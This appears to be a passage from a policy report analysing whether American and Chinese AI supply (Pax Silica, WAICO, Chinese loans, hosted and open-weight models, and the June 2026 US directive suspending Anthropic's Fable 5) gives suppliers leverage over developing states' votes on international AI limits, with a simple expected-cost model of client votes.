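Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, also reflects the American approach to regulation. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the initiative was always more about AI than semiconductors, noting that the declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. It adds that the initiative seems to serve as the public face of Washington's campaign to promote American AI technology abroad.

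At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan has published. The statement is separate from the Pax Silica declaration, which had 24 signatories at the time, so at least 11 of the 35 had not joined Pax Silica. Bahrain was one of them. Qatar and the UAE, which had already joined, also signed the statement. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to sign, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. The State Department has published the full list of signatories.

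The statement's signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They do not reject strict regulation or compare it with anything, so MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory* (2026) overstates the commitment when it summarises it as pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". The other commitments are just as weakly worded. The signatories "plan to deepen cooperation", "seek to foster" private investment, "endeavor to facilitate" flows of venture capital and "will also explore" joint exports of AI technology. The statement has no deadlines, no means of checking compliance and no penalties.

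It also contains nothing about catastrophic risk, capability thresholds or votes in international bodies. The closest it comes to safety is the phrase "secure and trusted", which describes the AI systems that people should be free to "test, deploy, and scale". If the General Assembly voted on a resolution that called for independent testing of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a signatory such as Kazakhstan could vote either way without contradicting the text. It could vote in favour and argue that testing makes AI trustworthy, or vote against and argue that the requirement would slow growth.

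American officials would probably prefer the second. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who speaks for the initiative, as saying that "there's no ceiling to technology". The National (2026) also reports him saying that the administration sees AI's danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", and that this has led to a careful approach to releasing the most advanced models. A signatory could share that concern and still want an international limit. Voting for one would break no promise, but it would mean publicly disagreeing with a government whose technology the signatory hopes to buy.

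The European Union joined Pax Silica at the June summit and kept its own compute threshold, which is binding and applies to American companies. Membership is therefore compatible with an AI limit, at least for a partner with a market as large as the EU's. El Salvador and Panama joined at the same summit, but it is less clear that Washington would accept limits from them as readily.

### Terms on conduct in international bodies

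No known published American document makes AI supply depend on a vote about AI limits. The executive order, the call for proposals and the Joint Statement contain no such term, and Commerce mentions none in its announcement of the Qatar deal. A newer Pax Silica text covers only the same subjects as the earlier ones. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the ten signatories agreed in November to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour.

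This absence is some evidence against the third premise, but it isn't conclusive. Commercial contracts and individual export licences are usually confidential, and a diplomat who wanted to link a chip order to a vote would probably do it in conversation rather than in writing. But the United States has been open about other conditions that might embarrass a partner, such as the UAE's promise to align its security regulations. If it routinely wanted UN support in return for these deals, it could have asked for it in similarly vague words.

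In trade negotiations, the United States has asked a developing state to change its position on a digital issue in an international body. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to "support a permanent moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions" at the World Trade Organization. The moratorium, which stops governments from taxing digital imports such as downloads and streamed films, had been opposed by few countries as prominently as Indonesia. In return, Indonesia wanted lower tariffs on its exports to the United States. The case shows that Washington is willing to ask for such a promise. It is weaker evidence on whether AI supply would be enough to obtain one, because access to the American market is worth far more to most developing states than access to American AI.

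Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025 that contain digital clauses. Both agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Malaysia also agreed to consult Washington before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. This clause comes closest to giving Washington a say in Malaysia's foreign policy, but it concerns trade agreements, and an international treaty on AI safety would not obviously count as one.

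Each agreement, once signed, would take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose the tariffs that the two states had bargained to reduce, which gave those states less reason to complete the procedures quickly. The clauses are therefore better evidence of what Washington asks for than of what its partners will do.

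The export programme also leaves officials a lot of discretion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) links the programme to "alignment with U.S. national security and foreign policy objectives". Designated packages receive their benefits "when in the U.S. interest as determined by U.S. government officials". The Secretary of State, whose diplomats lobby other governments before UN votes, also chairs the group that coordinates the financing. An official could reward a helpful vote with a faster loan referral under the existing rules. There is no public evidence that any official has done so, but the programme approved its first packages in November 2026, so there has been little time for evidence to emerge.

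### Is the programme big enough to be statecraft?

Some doubt whether the American effort can influence anyone. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and have questioned why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in July 2026 that the US government had damaged its own hopes of exporting AI by holding back Anthropic's latest models that June.

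American officials warned in July that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy, IANS reported. The departments are unlikely to closely track how each potential buyer votes in UN committees while they struggle to promote 33 export packages.

The companies in the consortia want to sell, and if a sale depends on how a foreign ministry tells its diplomats to vote, they may lose it for reasons unrelated to their product. They would have good reason to lobby against such a condition, as a Chinese competitor would to tell the buyer about it. A programme that relies on private companies to find customers is therefore an awkward way to collect votes, though it could still be a good way to win governments over more slowly, through years of shared standards, training and technical advice.

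Small sums could also have a large effect in small countries. In July 2026 the State Department invited applications to the Pax Fund, which draws on money Congress had set aside for semiconductors. Tanner and colleagues report that the department expected to sign three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. A $50 million agreement would pay for about a dozen grants the size of the University of Cape Town's.

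The department wants to use the money first for a platform that verifies where shipments of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Panama would get faster trade, and the United States would see more clearly where the chips and minerals are going.

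## What does Chinese AI supply offer, and what does it ask in return?

China has no close equivalent to the approved packages that the United States offers. A government that wants Chinese AI can get machines and cloud services from Huawei or Alibaba, a loan from a state bank and training from a Chinese ministry. It can also download a Chinese model without dealing with anyone. China is strong in networks and downloadable models but short of advanced chips, so it can withhold different things from its clients than the United States can.

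### What China can deliver

Huawei's main business in developing states has long been telecoms. A common estimate, now several years old, puts its share of Africa's 4G networks at about 70%, and most Africans who use AI reach it through a mobile network. Chinese equipment appeals partly because it is often cheaper and quicker to install than Western equipment. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Huawei also holds critical positions in the AI stacks of several countries in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that this gives Beijing leverage. Basu gives no figures for how heavily these countries rely on Huawei. Richardson and colleagues' low count of Chinese-operated data centres suggests that heavy reliance is confined to a fairly small group of states.

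Chinese cloud companies are expanding from this low base. Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024. In 2025 Alibaba opened data centres in Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia and announced its first in Brazil. Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, but did not say how much it would spend abroad.

Chips are the weak point in China's AI supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Kessler had an interest in making American controls look effective, but Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will be far behind Nvidia in 2026.

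Malaysia's experience suggests that American export rules, as well as limited supply, can be an obstacle to using Chinese chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break those rules. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks almost at once, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

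Chinese models spread abroad much more easily. Alibaba said in September 2025 that users had downloaded its Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. Automated systems that repeatedly download the same files inflate such counts, but they inflate the American figures too. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that new Chinese open models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than new American ones. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

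China has also promised training. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI courses to developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. This would make little difference to India, but eight trained officials could be most of the AI staff in a small country's government.

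### Two data-centre projects

In September 2018 Nigeria borrowed about $328 million from the Export-Import Bank of China for the second phase of a national network of fibre-optic cables and data centres, with Huawei as the contractor. Nigeria's Debt Management Office has said that the country's Chinese loans carry 2.5% interest over 20 years, with no principal due for the first seven.

On those terms Nigeria would pay $8.2 million a year in interest for seven years, then about $30 million a year for 13 years. At 7%, the rate used earlier to illustrate an American loan guarantee, the interest alone would be about $23 million a year. The Chinese terms would save Nigeria nearly $15 million a year at first, and a later government would make the larger repayments.

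The bank's main condition is commercial. Its concessional loans normally require borrowers to use a Chinese contractor and make at least half of their purchases from China, much like the American programme's rule on hardware. Nigeria also waived its sovereign immunity, which would let the bank pursue any state property except military and diplomatic assets if Nigeria lost an arbitration case. Nigerian legislators objected in 2020 that the waiver put the country's sovereignty at risk. Ministers correctly answered that such waivers are ordinary in international lending.

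Senegal's national data centre shows more clearly what a client could lose. It opened in 2021 at Diamniadio, near Dakar, and cost 46 billion CFA francs (about $84 million). A Chinese loan paid for it, and Huawei provided equipment and technical support. President Macky Sall, citing digital sovereignty, ordered the government to move all its data there from servers abroad. This made Senegal harder to cut off in one way, because the machines are on its own soil. But if Huawei stopped supplying parts and support, that could eventually disrupt every government service hosted there, not just AI.

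New loans on this scale are now scarce. Researchers at Boston University counted $2.1 billion in Chinese loans to African governments and state companies in 2024, for all purposes, down from a peak of $28.8 billion in 2016. A government hoping for a Chinese loan today has reason to please the lender, even though it can be less confident of getting the loan.

Old loans still matter when a borrower can't repay. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and agreed in 2023 to restructure about $6.3 billion of debt to other governments, including roughly $4.1 billion owed to China. It needed China's consent for the deal, and most of the borrowed money had gone on infrastructure such as roads and power stations. China's leverage over a state's AI policy may therefore come more from past loans for such projects than from supplying data centres.

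### What the loan contracts require

The best evidence on Chinese loan terms is *How China Lends* (2021), in which Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. More than 90% of the contracts allowed the lender to cancel and demand immediate repayment after a significant change of law or policy in the borrower's country or in China. All the China Development Bank contracts treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. Half of them also covered actions against the interests of "a PRC entity", a phrase broad enough to include a Chinese company.

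Chinese lenders write political conditions into loans, but Gelpern and colleagues report none on AI policy or votes at the UN. The closest conditions are the clauses on changes of law. If a borrower banned its ministries from using Chinese models that had not passed a safety test, a lender could argue that the ban was a significant change of policy, or that it harmed a Chinese company. A vote for a General Assembly resolution would be much harder to fit under either clause, because the resolution would not change any law.

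Calling in a loan is also a drastic step. A government that had to repay $328 million at once might default, and the bank would lose its money over a matter that meant little to it. These clauses probably matter more as a warning than as something a lender expects to use.

No known Chinese contract or training offer makes supply depend on a client's AI laws or votes. The same is true of the American documents, but the absence is weaker evidence in China's case. Every contract signed after 2014 in the sample Gelpern and colleagues studied contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause, and Chinese lenders publish no call for proposals against which anyone could check the other contracts. The sample was also limited to contracts that had become public, which may differ from those that stayed secret.

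### Hosted and downloaded models

Suppose the tax ministry builds its assistant on Qwen. If it pays Alibaba to host the model, Alibaba can suspend the account, raise the price or switch to a version that behaves differently. The ministry can avoid all three risks by running a downloaded copy on its own servers.

The ministry would still want improvements. If the assistant is worth $2 million a year and the next version of Qwen would raise that to $2.3 million, going without the new version costs $300,000 a year. Losing a hosted service could cost the full $2 million. A developer can hardly keep published weights from one country, because anyone who has them can pass them on. To deny a model to Uganda, Alibaba would have to withhold the weights from everyone. It is unlikely to do that because of a vote in New York, though it may for commercial reasons, as it did in 2025 when it kept its largest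 model, Qwen3-Max, closed.

Downloadable models therefore give China less leverage than anything else it supplies, though they can still carry influence. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever a client ran it. Skilled users can undo some of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry with few programmers would probably use the model unmodified.

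Open weights also give client states their own reason to oppose some AI limits. Under a treaty that banned developers from publishing the weights of any model above a certain capability threshold, Uganda, whose government-backed model is built on Qwen, would lose its source of free upgrades. It might vote against the treaty alongside China without fearing China. Its vote would still result from its dependence, since it would lose much less if it rented closed models. This is a gap in the five-premise argument, because supply can change what a state wants even if the supplier has no leverage or doesn't use it.

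### How WAICO works

China has also created an organisation around its offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had signed by the end of that month, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, and all but a few are in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry counted 38 by November. India has not joined, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

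Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council of all its members, which takes the decisions. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 did and nobody abstained, 18 votes could carry a decision. On this account, China has one vote and no veto.

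WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The scale has a special class for the poorest countries. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Huawei could therefore donate to a body that helps governments choose suppliers. Members can leave with at least a year's notice.

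The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it; its legislature did so on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Magliveras finds it odd that WAICO could begin work with three members while the other signatories were still deciding whether to ratify. Until they do, their signatures commit them to very little.

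WAICO's most practical task is to match supply with demand among its members. Cambodia's prime minister called for wider access to advanced models and computing power at the Shanghai conference, according to Caixin Global. A Cambodian ministry might register such a need with WAICO, which would look for a member able to meet it. Malaysia could offer data-centre space and Brazil researchers, but China is the only member that can supply nearly every layer of the AI stack. Even a neutral matching service would therefore send much of its business to Chinese companies.

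### Safety and sovereignty in the agreement

One of WAICO's four stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The American-led Joint Statement contains no such promise. But Magliveras's account of the WAICO agreement includes no capability threshold, duty to test models or penalty. By that account, the agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

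Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles, which neither of the UN's two new AI bodies can do. That would make it a more serious place to set limits than the Global Dialogue. However, China has a reason to avoid this. Hardly any other member trains models near the frontier, so a WAICO training threshold would restrict China but not its American competitors.

According to SESEC's summary, the agreement also commits WAICO to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Governments could cite sovereignty to argue for or against limits on AI. A government could use it to justify refusing foreign inspectors, who might be needed to check that nobody was training a model above an agreed threshold. It could also use it to justify passing a stricter AI law than China would like and telling Chinese companies to comply.

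Some of the agreement's wording predates it. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China wanted the organisation to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" among its members. The same three items appear in the agreement's list of functions and in a declaration by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. In the declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces, the bloc also calls for a balance between development and security in international AI rules.

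Diplomats reuse agreed language because it saves them from negotiating it again. If a draft UN resolution called for limits that "balance development and security", a delegate whose government had already signed those words would have little ground to object, even if the words weakened the text, and China would not need to threaten anyone. But governments can disagree about what such vague phrases require, so the phrases are a weak way to control a vote on a specific numerical limit.

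### Wider access or Chinese-led standards?

WAICO's supporters say it gives developing states more access and a greater voice. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that it strengthens the representation of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Their case has some merit. The Council can admit any state, with no stated criteria, and Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's. Lesotho has no comparable role in the company policies and American laws that set most thresholds today.

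Critics see WAICO as a route to Chinese-led standards. Basu expects China to use it to build a preliminary consensus among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that as China's regulatory standards spread, its companies can export models more easily while American companies face higher costs. If a WAICO working group adopted a Chinese chatbot safety test and members wrote it into their purchasing rules, for example, Chinese models would already have passed, and American companies would have to adapt or lose the contracts.

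The content of such a test would also matter for AI limits. China's 2024 security standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, many of which concern what a model says, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass a test based on that list and still help someone make a biological weapon. But Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to severe risks, and a national safety framework of September 2025 covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. Chinese-led standards could therefore be looser than American practice on some dangers and stricter on others.

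SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The voting rules favour pluralism, because the other members could outvote China by a wide margin. But delegates from small ministries rarely bring their own draft technical standards. China hosts the headquarters and has far more engineers than any other member, so it will probably write many of the first drafts. The Council tries to decide by consensus, so it may change those drafts only a little.

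The membership list is early evidence of how far Chinese supply wins political support. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, and within two months dozens of them had signed up to one. But the list only partly matches China's AI customers. Chinese companies operate data centres in Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, but only Zambia and Senegal were among the first 37 signatories. Neither Nigeria, which has a Huawei network and a Chinese loan, nor Uganda was on the list. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia signed less than a year after negotiating digital trade terms with Washington.

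## Can a supplier turn dependence into pressure on a vote?

China's AI customers and WAICO's signatories overlap only partly, so dependence does not automatically lead to political support. A client will change its vote only if it believes that the supplier could harm it for voting against the supplier's wishes and would take the trouble to do so.

### Hirschman and the power to stop trading

The core of the claim comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished two ways in which trade makes a country more powerful. Imports give it goods that it could use in a war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. The influence effect, which is the one that matters for votes, is its power to interrupt trade with partners that depend on it.

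The influence effect grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new buyers for most of its exports, while Germany would have lost little. Germany had also paid above world prices for farm goods, so Bulgarian growers had no equally good alternative customer. Hirschman expected people whose income depended on such trade to press their own government to stay friendly with the other country. A subsidised AI package could work in much the same way, because a client that lost the package would also lose the subsidy.

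The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in *Economic Interdependence, Bargaining Power, and Political Influence* (1988), though, that being the less dependent partner isn't enough to obtain a vote. A country in a strong position can use its advantage to get a better price, but it can't then use the same advantage to get a political concession. On this view, a supplier gets a vote only if it wants the vote more than anything else it could get with that advantage.

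### Farrell and Newman on hubs

Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks in which a few hubs serve almost everyone. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU sanctions, after pressure from Washington. A state can also watch what passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect. The US Treasury did this when it used SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing.

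Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. Most discussion has been about the chokepoint, but a hosted model also lets its owner monitor how customers use it. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has promised to tell the US government about significant misuse patterns. There is no sign that American officials use this arrangement to read foreign ministries' prompts. Even so, a ministry that drafted its voting instructions on a hosted American model would have reason to wonder who else could see them.

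### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of what was then its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

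The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's case as put by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

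The legal basis was new. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and a person who sends a question to Fable never sees the model's weights or code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

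Other governments began asking for exceptions almost immediately. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks at the G7 summit in France, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to the model for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

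The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. None of these terms concerned the conduct of a foreign government.

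### How foreign governments reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's senior official for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the G7 that all democratic countries should have access to models that could protect their critical infrastructure, according to his official website (PMINDIA, 2026).

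India also sought a promise that its access to American AI would continue. Speaking about talks in Washington in late June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the Americans had assured India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that his ministry was meanwhile building its own capacity to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos 5.

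In the same briefing, Krishnan said that it was not yet time to regulate AI. He described this as a position India already held, which weakens the case that his two remarks reflected a bargain. Eight days earlier, while both models were still offline, Prime Minister Modi had called for common standards and testing frameworks for AI, so any fear among Indian officials that such talk might delay the return of access was not strong enough to stop him.

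### What the directive proves

The directive shows that the US government can cut off every user worldwide from a hosted model within hours. The government did this without publishing criteria and, at first, without exempting allies. For hosted models, this strongly supports the second premise, that dependence gives a supplier leverage. It has little bearing on chips already installed in a client country or on models the client has downloaded.

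Even for hosted models, the loss was limited. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers had to use the next-best model instead of the best one for less than three weeks. That could matter to a bank looking for flaws in its software, but a tax ministry with an assistant that answers routine questions might not have noticed.

The directive was also not aimed at anyone's vote, and it would have been poorly suited to that purpose. A threat over a vote has to single out one client, but Commerce's letter affected everyone, including Americans and governments that vote with the United States on nearly everything.

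Cutting off a single government would be technically easier, because a company can close a ministry's account without checking users' nationality. It would be harder to justify on the grounds Commerce used in June, since a UN vote has nothing to do with military intelligence. But the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the letter, also permits controls that further American foreign policy, so a determined administration might find a legal route.

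### When should a client vote its own view?

A client government can be thought of as comparing two amounts. It votes its own view when

B > q × L,

where B is the benefit of voting that way, q is the chance that the supplier retaliates because of the vote, and L is what the client would then lose, net of its best alternative. L is the loss worked out earlier: the cost of switching or the value of the service, whichever is smaller.

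All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a client would value a strict international AI limit at $500 million, and its vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the limit passes. Its influence on the outcome is then worth $50,000. Suppose it also gains $100,000 worth of goodwill, at home and among like-minded states, by voting as it believes. So

B = $500 million ÷ 10,000 + $100,000 = $150,000.

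If the supplier retaliated, the client would lose its tax assistant, which is worth $2 million (L). Voting its own view is worth $150,000 to the client (B), so it does so only while the expected loss from retaliation is smaller than that. The expected loss is $100,000 if the chance of retaliation (q) is 5%, and the client votes its own view, but at 10% the loss rises to $200,000 and it votes with its supplier. It changes sides at q = B ÷ L, or 7.5%.

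The result depends heavily on what the supplier could take away:

| What the client would lose | L | Chance of retaliation above which it votes with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade to a model it already runs | $300,000 | 50% |
| The tax assistant | $2 million | 7.5% |
| Payroll, tax records and identity system in one cloud account | $40 million | about 0.4% |

The client in the top row would give way only if it saw at least a 50% chance of retaliation. The client in the bottom row would give way at a chance of 1 in 200, even if nobody had made a threat.

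Only the extra risk created by the vote belongs in q. If a client sees a 10% chance of losing access next year if it votes with its supplier and a 12% chance if it doesn't, q is 2%. With the tax assistant at stake, the expected cost of voting its own view is then only $40,000. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that the other side will be safe if it complies.

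The June directive therefore had a mixed effect on American leverage. It probably made many governments think a cut-off more likely. But according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the US government never published a standard for what had triggered the action or what had satisfied its concern. A dependent state that cannot tell what causes a cut-off has little reason to change its vote to avoid one, though it has good reason to look for other suppliers.

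### Why one vote can be cheap to influence

The client in the example values the limit at $500 million, but its vote is so unlikely to decide the result that it would give up that chance for $50,001. How much it wants the limit therefore has little effect on its decision, and it votes its own view mostly because of goodwill.

Suppose that 60 clients are in the same position and that their votes together would decide the result. If they all give way, they lose a limit worth $30 billion to them. But each client, acting alone, compares the $150,000 it expects to gain by voting for the limit with the $200,000 it expects to lose, and votes with the supplier. Together, they give up the limit to avoid expected losses of $12 million, which is 1/2,500 of what the limit is worth to them.

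*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider could buy the result of a vote for very little. The outsider promises each voter a large payment if its vote decides the result and a token payment if it doesn't. Each voter then does better by accepting, whatever it expects the others to do. When they all accept, the margin is too wide for any single vote to be decisive, so the outsider makes only the token payments. A real supplier is unlikely to offer terms like these, but threats have a similar advantage, because the supplier never has to carry out a threat that works.

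Clients can resist pressure by agreeing to vote as a bloc, as the Group of 77 often tries to do, because each client then helps decide how dozens of states vote. A client is also harder to pressure when the contest is close. If the chance of one vote being decisive rose to 1 in 100, the client's influence on the outcome would be worth $5 million to it, and no threat to its $2 million assistant could change its vote.

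### Would the supplier retaliate?

A supplier could easily find out how a state voted. Any member of the General Assembly can ask for a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes each state's vote. American law has long required the State Department to report to Congress on how often other members vote with the United States, so understaffed export officials would not need to collect these records themselves.

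Whether the supplier would care about the vote is less certain. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke at the February 2026 summit about rejecting global governance of AI. A government with that view will oppose a UN limit, but it can also ignore one. The United States opposed the 2025 resolution on nuclear command, lost the vote and took on no legal duty. It would have more reason to care about a limit that client states would enforce against American products within their own borders.

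Retaliation also has to gain the supplier more than it costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defeating a limit is worth $10 billion to a supplier. If one client's vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, that vote is worth $1 million to the supplier. Cutting the client off would end a $2 million contract. If it also made other customers wary enough to reduce $5 billion of sales by 0.1%, the supplier would lose another $5 million. Because retaliation comes after the vote, it can only affect future votes. The $7 million loss would therefore make sense only if the example secured at least seven other votes of similar value.

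The reaction to the June directive suggests that the damage to trust can be substantial. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the directive showed that the strategy behind the AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to American decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Customers also had alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week before its 16 June article, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, all came from Chinese companies.

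Lost trust can take years to rebuild. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the directive with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After the leaks, foreign customers looked for data centres and providers outside the United States, and their distrust outlasted the Obama administration's reforms. Woodward and Rogoyski point to GPS. The possibility alone that the United States might deny the signal in a crisis led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems.

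These reactions followed a cut-off that officials justified on security grounds. A cut-off over a UN vote would be harder to defend, and other customers would probably trust the supplier even less.

The threat may be more serious than this arithmetic suggests, because officials decide on a cut-off while companies bear most of its cost. In June officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a product three days after its launch, even though, by the company's account, hundreds of millions of people could use it. Rozenshtein thought at the time that the government would want a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry, and the government settled within three weeks. Officials might worry less about cutting off a low-income client, whose contracts are too small to matter to the industry.

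The directive therefore makes retaliation credible when American officials see a threat to national security. But a supplier that openly cut off a country over its vote on a non-binding resolution would still seem to lose more than it gained.

### Threats, withheld favours and anticipation

An open threat raises q, but it can also raise B, because a government that defies a foreign threat may become more popular at home and one that gives in may look weak. The threat also gives the rival supplier a chance to offer a replacement. If the client defies the threat and the supplier does nothing, other clients learn that the supplier was bluffing.

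A supplier can avoid much of this by withholding a favour. The November chip rule gave American officials new opportunities to do that. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials can therefore delay chips for an Indonesian company without taking away anything the company already has.

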